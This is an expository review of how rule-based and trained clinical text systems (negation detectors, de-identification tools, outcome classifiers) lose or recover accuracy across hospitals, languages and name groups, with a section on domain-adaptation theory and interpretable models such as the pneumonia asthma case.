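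When the researchers kept the Utah parser but trained a new classifier on 41,189 Pittsburgh visits, AUC fell further, from 0.87 to 0.84. The parser missed nearly half of the findings, and the classifier could learn only from those it extracted. Replacing the Utah parser with the Pittsburgh one raised AUC to 0.91. In Utah, however, replacing the imported Pittsburgh parser with the local one lowered AUC from 0.94 to 0.91, so the quality of the parser mattered more than where it was developed.

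The exchange also exposed a shift unrelated to language, in how soon notes were filed. On the day a patient registered, the Pittsburgh system had an AUC of 0.80 in Pittsburgh and 0.65 in Utah. By the end of that day, 60% of Pittsburgh's visits had a note on file, compared with 38% of Utah's. A day later the notes had arrived, and the system did about as well in Utah as in Pittsburgh.

### Failures before the software reads a word

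Late notes are one of several problems that arise before any rule or model can run. The eMERGE network, a group of American medical centres that combine genetic data with health records, encountered many more. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a one-year project in which nine sites added text processing to six programs that find patients with particular conditions, then shared the programs.

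One program searched for patients with atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. It missed many patients at one test site because doctors there had kept many of the relevant skin clinic records on paper, and nobody had converted them into machine-readable text. Neither better rules nor a better model could have found these patients.

Other programs called for "radiology notes", but the sites had no common category of that name, so staff had to decide which of their own document types matched. They had to do the same for medical specialties and for sections inside notes. At some sites the notes included general educational leaflets for patients, which lowered accuracy because the leaflets mention diseases the patient may not have.

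Some obstacles were purely technical or legal. One site rewrote a program from Ruby into Python, another needed extra approval before it could process notes, and a third had to settle whether its software was protected intellectual property before sharing it. Instructions were often incomplete, so staff had to work out from the code what input a program required.

Once the programs were running, they made familiar errors. One counted "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present" as a case of the condition. A program for patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease did worse at the second site, possibly because its trained component relied on counts of certain features in a patient's record. Those counts depend on how much the hospital writes down as well as how ill the patient is.

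The network judged that adding text processing maintained or improved accuracy for five of the six programs. That judgment may be generous, since precision for familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited cholesterol disorder, fell from 96–98% to 74–96%.

### The cost and yield of local repair

Five of the studies show how much of a lost score local work recovered. All scores are percentages, but the studies use different measures, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

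| System | Home | Away, out of the box | Away, after repair | Local material used for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma rules, Mayo to Sanford (F1) | 93.7 | 81.3 | 90.8 | Records of about 300 children |
| Pneumonia rules, VA to Utah, discharge summaries (F1) | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 267 labelled notes of all types, 34 new rules |
| Hip replacement rules, Mayo to Michigan, approach (accuracy) | 99.2 | 96.6 | 99.0 | Registry entries for about 2,000 operations |
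| CancerBERT, Minnesota to Mayo (F1) | – | 86.4 | 92.5 | About 110 labelled documents |
| Influenza classifier, Utah to Pittsburgh (AUC) | 93 | 87 | 84 | 41,189 visits, mostly untested patients and some with laboratory results |

Repair recovered about three quarters of the lost performance for the asthma rules, half for the pneumonia rules on discharge summaries, and nearly all of the small loss for the hip rules. CancerBERT closed most of its gap with a locally developed model. The influenza classifier got worse because the researchers had retrained the part that already worked.

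The pneumonia team labelled 267 Utah notes to find out which rules were missing, although editing rules is often presented as needing no labelled data. CancerBERT needed fewer than half as many documents. The comparison isn't exact, since the breast cancer annotators had to mark every relevant phrase and the pneumonia annotators gave each note a single yes or no. Still, these studies don't support the idea that repairing rules takes much less labelling than retraining a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

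The best estimate of hours also comes from the pneumonia study, in which Chapman and colleagues put the time for one note at two to three minutes. At that rate, the 267 notes took clinicians roughly 9 to 13 hours, another 300 notes for the final test would add 10 to 15 hours, and the original development on 800 VA notes would have taken 27 to 40 hours. These figures exclude the time spent writing rules. The eMERGE sites reported taking six months or more to develop and check a program and only weeks to install it elsewhere. But the sites gave these figures from memory and included time spent waiting for colleagues, so Pacheco and colleagues could not estimate the hours of work.

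Labelling takes almost no work if a hospital already has the correct labels in another database. Michigan had a registry of joint replacements, and the influenza teams had laboratory results. The Duke de-identification team's lists of patients and clinics helped in a similar way. Iowa had no registry, so a nurse reviewed 100 operation reports by hand.

Rules have a clearer advantage in that repairing them is less likely to break something else. The pneumonia team's 34 rules removed errors without adding any. Further training can make a model worse at something it did well, as happened with names in the Oxford records and with tumour locations in CancerBERT. Edits to a rule list can also do harm, but mostly at sites where they weren't tested, which is why Han and colleagues hesitated to send Michigan's changes back to the Mayo Clinic.

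Keeping local changes separate avoids that risk. The pneumonia team put Utah's rules in a separate set of files and left the shared classification logic unchanged. But each hospital then runs a slightly different detector under the same name, so checks on one version don't cover the others.

Each version also needs ongoing checks after the move. Ye and colleagues point out that section names and templates change within a single hospital, and they recommend monitoring accuracy continuously, which means someone has to keep labelling notes for as long as the system is in use.

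## Tests across languages, dialects and names

A hospital that adopts software from another country may have to adapt it to a new language as well as to new headings and abbreviations. NegEx is easy to adapt because it needs little more than a new phrase list to run on Swedish notes. Researchers have made versions in several languages, and most of the work was on the phrase list.

### Translating the phrases

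Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, translated 148 English phrases with a dictionary and Google Translate, then adapted them to Swedish grammar. "No" has three forms in Swedish (*ingen*, *inget*, *inga*), depending on the noun. Swedish also puts "not" before the verb in subordinate clauses, so "has not" needed a second version, "not has".

On 558 sentences that contained at least one of the 41 most frequent phrases, recall was 81.9%, almost the same as the English version's 82.4% on such sentences. Precision was 75.2%, compared with 84.5% in English. Some of the loss in precision came from features of Swedish. *Utan* can mean "without", which starts a negation, or "but", which ends one. *Icke* ("non-") was wrong all seven times it occurred, because it was part of a disease name such as *icke allergisk astma* (non-allergic asthma). Dropping *icke* and adding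 a rule for *utan* raised precision only to 77.9%.

The kind of text probably explains part of the rest. The English test used discharge summaries, while the Swedish one used the part of the record where doctors weigh possible diagnoses. A fifth of the sentences the program wrongly marked as negated were ones the annotators had called ambiguous.

In *Extending the NegEx Lexicon for Multiple Languages*, Chapman, Hillert and colleagues compiled lists of negation cues in Swedish, French and German and recorded what did not translate directly. French has four forms of "no". In English, "declines" negates the words after it, but its German counterpart can negate words before or after it. "Denies" made up 28% of the definite negations in their English notes but was not a frequent cue in the other three languages.

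Some negations are part of a longer word. German *problemlos* means "without problems", and Swedish *diabetesfri* means "free of diabetes". NegEx misses these for the same reason it misses "afebrile", and German and Swedish speakers can form such words freely. The French version of NegEx still did well on heart clinic notes, with a recall of 85% and a precision of 89%.

### A missing German word

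Cotik, Roller and colleagues (2016) were the first to test the German list on patient notes. In *Negation Detection in Clinical Reports Written in German*, they ran it on 175 short clinical notes and eight discharge summaries of kidney patients. They compared it with a longer list of their own and with a crude baseline that marks a finding as absent if any word from a short list occurs in the same sentence.

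| Method | Recall, clinical notes | F1, clinical notes | Recall, discharge summaries | F1, discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated list, 167 phrases | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Translated list plus *keine* | – | 0.94 | – | 0.92 |
| Longer list, 506 phrases | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Crude baseline | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

*Keine*, the form of "no" used before feminine and plural nouns, accounted for about two thirds of the negations in the clinical notes, and adding that one word nearly closed the gap. The translators may not have overlooked it, because they had written some entries as patterns that cover several endings, and Cotik and colleagues left those patterns out of this test. Without *keine*, the program ran normally but missed 64% of the negated findings.

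Word order was harder to fix than vocabulary. Some German verbs split in two, with the finding in between. *Wies ... zurück* means "rejected" and *wies ... nach* means "demonstrated", so a cue shortened to *wies* would match both, despite their opposite meanings. *Nicht* ("not") can come before or after the finding. The list treated it as a forward cue, so the program marked the finding in *Lymphozele nicht mehr sichtbar* ("lymphocele no longer visible") as present.

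In *A Case Study on Pros and Cons of Regular Expression Detection*, Profitlich and Sonntag (2021) replaced a list of 487 phrases with one of 56 to see how much of the long list was necessary. They tested both lists on further documents from the same project. With a five-word window, the short list had an F1 of 0.909 on discharge summaries and 0.971 on clinical notes, slightly better than the long list on both.

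The size of the window mattered more. A three-word window worked best for the clinical notes (0.979) and worst for the discharge summaries (0.854), where doctors put more adjectives between "no" and the finding. Both types of note were in the same language and from the same specialty.

Profitlich and Sonntag also tried writing rules over the grammatical structure of each sentence, as produced by a trained parser. Such rules should handle constructions that NegEx cannot express, such as *weder ... noch* ("neither ... nor"). But the parser often failed on sentences without a verb, which are common in medical notes, and replacing *keine* with *keinerlei*, which also means "no", changed its analysis of a sentence. Rules that depend on a learned component fail when that component fails, even if every rule is easy to read. Profitlich and Sonntag gave up on a numerical comparison.

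### Dutch rules and neural networks

*Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* compared a translated rule list with networks trained on Dutch notes. The rules came from a Dutch version of ConText with nearly 400 patterns. One network reads the words in sequence, and the other, RobBERT, is a transformer that had already learned from a large body of general Dutch text. The researchers trained the networks on nine tenths of a collection with 12,419 marked medical terms and tested them on the rest, in rotation. These are the F1 scores:

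| Type of note | Rules | Sequential network | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.961 |
| Discharge letters | 0.906 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| Specialist letters | 0.823 | 0.876 | 0.911 |
| General practitioners' entries | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.931 |

The rules did about as well as the sequential network on radiology reports, which are the most regular, but much worse on general practitioners' abbreviated entries. However, the networks had trained on such entries, while the rules were a mostly unedited translation of the English ones. As in the Dutch de-identification study, nobody measured how well the rules would have done after a similar amount of work.

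The researchers also sorted the errors by cause, though they agreed only moderately on the categories. The rules wrongly marked 331 terms as negated, compared with 85 for RobBERT. In 41% of those cases, the negation's scope was too long, because by default it runs to the end of the sentence. In another 36%, the negation word applied to a neighbouring word, as in "no further investigation of weight loss". Ending the scope at *wel* (roughly "but") would have prevented 18 of the errors.

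Dutch doctors also write a minus sign after a symptom to show that it is absent, as in "nauseous-". The rules had no entry for this sign, which caused 27% of their misses. Adding it to the list would create new errors, because the rules would then mark the infection in "infection-induced disease" as absent. The same sign caused 21% of RobBERT's misses. Combining the three systems by voting gave an F1 of 0.936, below RobBERT's 0.944.

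These studies show that translated rules can work well after a few corrections. None of them moved a trained model from one language to another, so they can't show whether rules or learned systems lose less performance in a new language. The two approaches do differ in the labelling they need, since Skeppstedt needed labelled sentences only to test the Swedish rules, while the Dutch networks needed thousands of labelled terms to learn the task.

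### Dialect and regional usage

The NegEx adaptations did not separate notes by region or by the dialect of the doctor or patient, so their results don't show how either kind of system copes with regional varieties of one language. Testing on a different language is a poor substitute. A German hospital knows that it must translate an English list, but it has no such warning with a dialect, because most words still match and the software misses only the expressions that differ. In an invented example, a symptom list with "sick" and "unwell" would miss a British patient who "has been poorly since Tuesday" unless it also included "poorly".

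In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) varied only the regional form of names, addresses and phone numbers in English clinical notes. They took notes from the MIMIC-III collection and replaced the removed identifiers with invented ones. BERT, which they had trained on 1,000 notes with American identifiers, had a recall of 0.99 on other notes with American identifiers, 0.97 with British ones, 0.98 with Australian ones and 0.99 with Canadian ones. The rule-based tool pyDeid had a recall of 0.68 on American identifiers and 0.71 to 0.74 on the others.

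Neither system lost much performance, but American clinicians had written the rest of each note. The experiment tested regional formats and names, while a dialect would also change the verbs, the words for symptoms and the grammar. Researchers have studied dialect more directly in filters for online posts.

### The same note with a different name

Names allow a cleaner test because researchers can insert different names into the same note, so any difference in recall must come from the names. Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, did this with 100 discharge notes from a Boston-area hospital group. They used 16 sets of names that differed in gender, associated race or ethnicity, popularity, and the decade in which the names were popular. They filled each note ten times from each set, producing 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

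The gap between groups is the average difference between each group's recall and the recall for all groups together. The table gives this gap in percentage points for some of the tools. The comparison by race covers names of medium popularity associated with White, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans.

| Tool | Kind | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Gap by race | Gap by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
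| Philter | Mainly rules | 79.4 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MIST | Learned | 75.1 | 47.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| NeuroNER | Learned | 94.4 | 94.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Amazon's medical service | Commercial | 92.5 | 92.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| flair | Learned | 97.4 | 92.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | Language model with a prompt | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Philter performed equally across racial groups, but it missed one name in five in each. Its reported precision may be too low, because Xiao and colleagues counted only names as correct and describe no step for excluding the dates and phone numbers that Philter also removes.

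NeuroNER had the largest gap by race. Its recall for one group differed by 8.9 points from its recall for all four together, and it did especially badly on Asian names. Subtracting 8.9 from its overall recall gives about 85%, which is still above Philter's 79%. This estimate is rough because the overall figure includes names outside the race comparison, but NeuroNER probably protected patients in its worst-served group better than Philter did, even though Philter's recall varied less by race.

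Across the nine older tools, average recall was higher for the rarest names associated with White Americans than for more common names associated with Asian Americans, so rarity alone can't explain the gap in recall.

The names that tools missed most often were also English words. "An Dizon" and "An Son" had the lowest recall, and "Cleveland Spikes" had the fifth lowest. To test whether this overlap caused the racial gap, the researchers ran the tools on only first names with another meaning, such as "Faith", "Prince" and "Young". Recall dropped for all the groups, but their ranking stayed much the same for every tool except one. Double meanings therefore explain many of the misses but not the difference between groups. GPT-4 had almost no trouble with these names.

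Most tools also had higher recall when the gender suggested by a name matched the note, as when a female name followed "Mrs." They had lower recall on long lists of medications with names scattered among them, where the surrounding words give few clues.

The name sets limit how far these results generalize. Each had only 20 first names and 20 surnames, and the researchers used American mortgage applications to link first names to race.

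### Names from other languages

Zambare and colleagues repeated their experiment with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali speakers, while the notes themselves stayed in English. They report recall on names separately for feminine and masculine names, shown here in that order:

| Origin of names | pyDeid (rules) | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Llama-70B (prompt only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
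| British | 0.85 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| French | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Bengali | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

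Philter's even results are not typical of all rule-based tools. pyDeid, which uses fixed lists and patterns, caught most British names but fewer than two thirds of Hindi and Bengali ones. BERT's results dropped further, from every British name to only about half of the Bengali ones, so the rules did better on the names that both systems handled worst.

ClinicalBERT caught nearly all the Bengali names, although it had trained on the same 1,000 notes as BERT. It had previously trained on MIMIC-III notes as well, and their wording may have helped it recognize where a name belongs. A hospital could not have predicted the difference from the 1,000 notes, because both models trained on them.

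Llama-70B, a large open model from Meta, had high recall on every group, but it flagged too much text that was not an identifier. Its precision over all identifiers was between 0.62 and 0.81 on the five sets of non-English identifiers. It was also slow, processing only about ten words per second on two graphics processors.

The paper's conclusion that gender made no difference is too strong for pyDeid, which caught 80% of feminine Mandarin names and 69% of masculine ones. The invented names came from a software library with short lists for some languages, so a few names could account for this gap.

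### Finding and fixing the gaps

A hospital can check whether a name list leaves out a group by comparing it with the patient register. It can find every missing name this way, without running the software or sorting patients by origin. A trained model has no such list, so the hospital would have to insert the names into sample notes and run the model on them, as Xiao and colleagues did. This takes little computing for a small model and needs no new annotation, since the researchers already know where they put each name. But the result depends on the sentence, and a model that detects a name after "Mr." may miss it in a medication list.

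Adding a missing name to the list is quick. But names such as "An", "Long" or "Can" are also ordinary words, so they need a rule about context, which is much harder to write.

Xiao and colleagues retrained NeuroNER on clinical notes filled with 160 names from all the groups they studied, then tested it on different names from the same groups. Recall rose from 95.3% to 97.8%, and the gap by race shrank from 4.4 points to 1.9. When they trained it on 160 of the most popular American names instead, recall fell to 86.5% and the gap by race grew to 6.5 points.

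Zambare and colleagues found that the benefit can extend to groups missing from the retraining data. They trained models on identifiers from several languages and regions, leaving out the one they then tested. Every model had a recall of at least 0.95 on the omitted group, and BERT's recall on Bengali identifiers rose from 0.75 to 0.995. Some of the training names were probably similar to the omitted ones, since Hindi and Bengali share many names. But a list with Hindi names catches only the Bengali names that are also on it, while a retrained model can learn to recognize an unfamiliar name from its position in the sentence.

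## Theory of why rules and trained models fail when data shift

Rules transferred better than trained models in some of the clinical comparisons and worse in others. Theory gives no reason to expect either to transfer consistently better. When a detector moves from one hospital to another, the limit on how much accuracy it can lose depends on how much the two hospitals' data differ, and that limit is the same whether a person or a training procedure produced the detector.

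### A limit for any fixed detector

Take a finished detector h that nobody changes after the move. For each input x, such as a medical term in its sentence, it gives an answer h(x), "absent" or "present". Let P be the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers at the home hospital, and Q the joint distribution at the new one. The detector errs on a particular set of cases, E, which contains every pair (x, y) where h(x) differs from the correct answer y. Its error rate is the probability of E, which is P(E) at home and Q(E) away. The change in error is therefore the difference between two probabilities of one set, and it can't exceed the largest such difference over all sets:

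|Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ the largest value of |Q(B) − P(B)| over all sets B

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two hospitals' data. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a "variation divergence" twice as large, so the error changes by at most half that divergence.

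If the distance is 0.1, no detector's error rate can rise by more than 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't depend on how h was produced, so it covers NegEx, a neural network and a program that always answers "present". The same argument works for recall if P and Q are restricted to the terms that doctors actually negated.

Two detectors can lose very different amounts within the limit, so it doesn't rank them. Suppose the only change is that 10% of sentences say "no fever" at the original hospital and "afebrile" at the new one, a distance of 0.1. NegEx would miss all the new sentences, while a classifier trained on notes full of "afebrile" would lose nothing. If the hospitals differed only in their section headings, NegEx would lose nothing, and a classifier that relied on headings might lose up to the full limit.

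### The bound for learned detectors

Nobody can reliably estimate the total variation distance from a limited sample of notes, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. It is also too strict, since it counts every difference between the hospitals, including those that affect no detector. They therefore derived a second bound for a learner that picks its detector from a fixed class of classifiers:

error away ≤ error at home + ½d + sampling term + λ

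- **Error at home** is the detector's error rate on the home hospital's data.
- **½d** measures how differently the two hospitals' inputs look to this class of classifiers. Take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree at home with how often they disagree at the new hospital. The term is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs.
- **The sampling term** is 4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m). It allows for estimating d from only m unlabelled inputs per hospital. D is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way, a measure of its flexibility, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
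- **λ** is the lowest combined error, home plus away, that any single classifier in the class can reach. It is large if the hospitals define the right answer differently, for example if only one of them counts "afebrile" as a negated fever.

A hospital can estimate d without labelling anything, by training a classifier to tell the home hospital's notes from its own. If the best classifier errs on 20% of the notes from each hospital, ½d is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. Under the bound, the away error can then be 60 percentage points above the home error, before adding λ. Hospitals have recognizable note templates, so the bound will often be this loose even when the detector transfers well.

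No one can estimate λ without labelled notes from the new hospital. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists two dozen groups of bounds of this kind, and about two thirds include a term that cannot be estimated. It also lists five impossibility results for learners without labelled data from the new source. All five include covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same, among the assumptions they consider.

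The bound does not necessarily favour rules. A class of simple rule lists has a small d because its members have less room to disagree, but its best member is also likely to be worse, which raises λ. In the extreme case, the class contains only NegEx, so d is zero and λ is NegEx's home error plus its away error. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound becomes "away error ≤ home error + home error + away error", which is true of every detector and so gives no information.

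### Why the home score is too high

Part of the drop in a detector's score at a new hospital can occur without any shift in the data. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a detector on the same 100 notes, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves each measured score by about 4 points in either direction. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will be about 86 on average. The developer reports that score, but the chosen version then scores about 80 on equally easy notes from another hospital. Versions of one program tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

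Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, gives an example of this selection effect with single-feature rules. On a dataset of 57 cases, the best rule scored 84.2% on the cases used to choose it. Rules chosen from two thirds of the cases averaged 71.5% on the rest. Holte also warns that in a medical dataset, a rule based on the patient's name could classify every training case correctly but be useless for new patients.

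Hand-written rules share this flaw, because a person who reads home notes, adds a phrase for each miss and reruns the program is also choosing among versions. Test cases can influence the choices of even careful teams. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods on 4,352 test patients. An earlier team had screened the input variables for one method, logistic regression, on the whole database, including the test patients. Cooper and colleagues kept that model for comparison and warned that its score could be biased.

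Testing a detector on notes from its own hospital that were not used in development removes luck, but not the detector's fit to local habits, because those notes come from the same doctors and templates. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think that a noticeable share of published transfer failures are unrecognized cases of such luck, but suspect that real differences between hospitals cause many of the failures.

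### Wordings nobody listed

Real differences in the data tend to damage rules and trained models in different ways. Rule lists typically fail because of gaps in coverage. In an invented example, a hospital's notes contain 1,000 medical terms, 200 of them negated. A NegEx-like program correctly handles 95% of negations whose cues are on its list, and wrongly marks 16 of the other 800 terms as absent. The list lacks the cues for 3% of negations at the original hospital and 30% at the new one.

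| | Home | New hospital | New hospital, one phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negations with a listed cue | 194 | 140 | 180 |
| Negations caught | 184 | 133 | 171 |
| Recall | 92% | 67% | 86% |
| Precision | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| F1 | 92% | 76% | 88% |

Recall falls by about 25 points and precision hardly changes. Better scope rules can't repair this, because recall can't exceed 70% while 30% of negations have unlisted cues. The share of such negations rises by 27 points, so the distance between the two hospitals' negated sentences is at least 0.27. If nothing else differs, no detector could lose more than 27 points of recall, so the loss here is close to the general limit.

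The last column assumes that a single phrase accounts for 40 of the 60 negations with unlisted cues, much as *keine* accounted for most of the German gap. Such gaps are easy to close once someone finds them, but the program doesn't flag unfamiliar cues. It marks the term as present, just as it would for a patient who has the symptom.

### Features that predict only at home

A trained model can use thousands of minor cues, so it may get an unlisted phrase right from the words around it. The same flexibility lets it pick up features that go with the right answer at one hospital only. Suppose the notes at home have a section called "Review of systems" in which doctors mostly list symptoms that the patient denies. Training gives that heading a weight of +1.2. With a starting value of −1.0, as in the earlier table of weights, a term under the heading scores +0.2 and comes out as absent even if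 no negative word is near it. At a hospital where doctors use the section for the symptoms a patient does have, the model would mark real symptoms as absent. (The heading and weight are invented.)

Lasko and colleagues trace such features to differences in which tests hospitals order, when they order them and how they record the results. A powerful enough model can draw inferences from the fact that a test took place on a weekend or that a particular machine took the X-ray. They object to calling this cheating, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. Failure on outside data is an old problem that also affected Homer Warner's 1961 program, the first to apply probabilities to symptoms and diseases.

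Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, measured how much information about the hospital a model's internal representation of a patient contains. They trained neural networks on records from three hospital systems to predict outcomes such as death and readmission, then tested them on a fourth. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from an ordinary network's representations 72% of the time. That network's AUC was 0.865 on the three training systems and 0.819 on the fourth. Training that penalized information about the hospital cut the classifier's accuracy to 40% and raised the AUC on the fourth system to 0.842, recovering half the loss without lowering the AUC on the training systems.

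Other attempts have been less successful. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training on pooled data with seven methods meant to make models rely on stable features. On chest X-rays from four sources, none of the seven was consistently better. The paper also tested the methods on intensive care data with a planted unstable feature, which was a copy of the correct answer with deliberate errors. In one version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients at the three training sites and for 90% at the test site. The methods gave small gains over ordinary training, and only when the planted feature was strongly misleading.

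Rules can also depend on unstable features. The Mayo Clinic's hip rules label an operation "uncemented" if the note doesn't mention cement, which works only where surgeons mention cement whenever they use it. Trained models also have coverage gaps. For example, "denies" carried almost no weight in a classifier trained on breast cancer notes. The difference is that developers can add a missing phrase to a rule list, but they can't remove an unstable feature from a neural network by deleting an entry.

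### When prior knowledge should win

A person who writes a rule brings knowledge from outside the home data, which should help most when labelled examples are few. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested an extreme version of this. Experts chose which variables mattered and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes then put the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally, without fitting anything to the outcomes. The scores below are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect.

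| Prediction | People | Variables | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted weights in the two small samples and lost in the large one. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. Exact weights matter little if their signs are right. For example, if two variables X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing variables but bad at combining them.

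None of these tests moved a formula to a different population, so they are only indirect evidence about distribution shift. They do suggest which parts of a detector are likely to keep working in a new population. Equal weights can't overfit the development data, and the direction of an effect probably changes less often between hospitals than its size. If a direction reverses, as with the invented heading above, equal weights fail along with the fitted ones. The method also requires each variable's effect to have the same direction whatever the values of the others.

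Holte's results are more about simplicity than expertise, because a program learned the one-feature rules from data. On 16 datasets then common in machine learning, the rules were on average 5.7 points less accurate than C4, a leading decision-tree learner of the time. On 14 of the datasets, the gap averaged only 3.1 points. On the other two, the rules reached 67.6% against C4's 99.2%, and 81.0% against 97.5%. Both of those datasets had many features with only a few possible values each, so one feature could not separate the classes. *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that even the small differences are significant. Holte split each dataset at random, so these tests involved no shift either.

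Hand-written constraints should therefore outperform learned ones when labelled data are scarce and the knowledge behind the constraints holds everywhere, as with the national format of social security numbers. They should do worse when the answer depends on too many combinations to write down and there are enough varied examples to learn them from. They have no special advantage when the knowledge is local, like NegEx's phrases from Pittsburgh.

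### The pneumonia rule

Besides accuracy after a move to new data, another reason to prefer rules is that people can inspect them. A readable system can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than an opaque one. The best-known example comes from a project Cooper and colleagues worked on, which aimed to find pneumonia patients with so little risk of dying that doctors could treat them at home.

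The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of the patients died. The researchers built each of the eight models on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. They measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. These error rates were within 1% of one another, whether the models predicted survival for 10% of patients or 60%. When the models predicted survival for about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died. By these scores, any of the models looked usable.

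*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program that learns rules from examples, trained on one of the project's datasets, learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. No doctor would have written that rule, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

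Suppose 5% of the asthma patients died with intensive care and 30% would have died at home (invented figures). A model that predicted 5% would be right in every test on hospital data, including tests at other hospitals that treated asthma the same way. But the model was meant to help decide whether to send patients home, and for that decision its estimate would be six times too low. Using the model would cause the shift by changing the treatment that had kept these patients alive. Removing the asthma rule would, if anything, have lowered the test score.

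A person who read the rule could see the danger. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. The team knew ways to remove it, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but stored it as a single weight that a person could change.

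The asthma rule was learned rather than written by hand, so its benefit came from people being able to read it. A readable model also does not have to be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that has one risk curve for each feature and a few charts for pairs of features. Its AUC on the 14,199 patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could delete or redraw the asthma curve.

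### How readable systems mislead

Reading a system's rules can also give false confidence. The new model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients got quicker or more intensive care. The 1990s rules did not show either pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the old program had not learned rules about chest pain or heart disease. Someone who deleted the asthma rule and found nothing else alarming could have thought the data were safe.

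Lasko and colleagues make a more basic criticism. The 1997 model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers stated that they assumed the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues argue that Caruana's group should have treated the asthma finding as evidence that this assumption was false. After the group changed the weights that looked wrong, the model still estimated survival with hospital care. A weight that looks reasonable could be just as misleading about treatment at home, and no reader would think to change it.

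This criticism is right about the repair, but it is not a reason to avoid reading the model. Lasko and colleagues themselves credit the readable model with exposing the problem. More testing on the same records could not have exposed it, because every patient in them had been in hospital.

A model's readability also depends on its size and on knowing how the data came about. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough to check one by one. For a second task, predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 3,956 features and examined its predictions for three patients instead of reading the whole model. Even a single curve can be misread. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database stored normal and missing values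 alike as zero, so a reader who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that these rates are equally safe.

### What a system does when nothing matches

Every detector needs a default output for cases that its makers did not foresee. NegEx defaults to "present". The pneumonia rule learner predicted death if no rule applied to a patient or the votes of conflicting rules were tied, because the researchers judged that wrongly keeping a patient in hospital was the less serious mistake.

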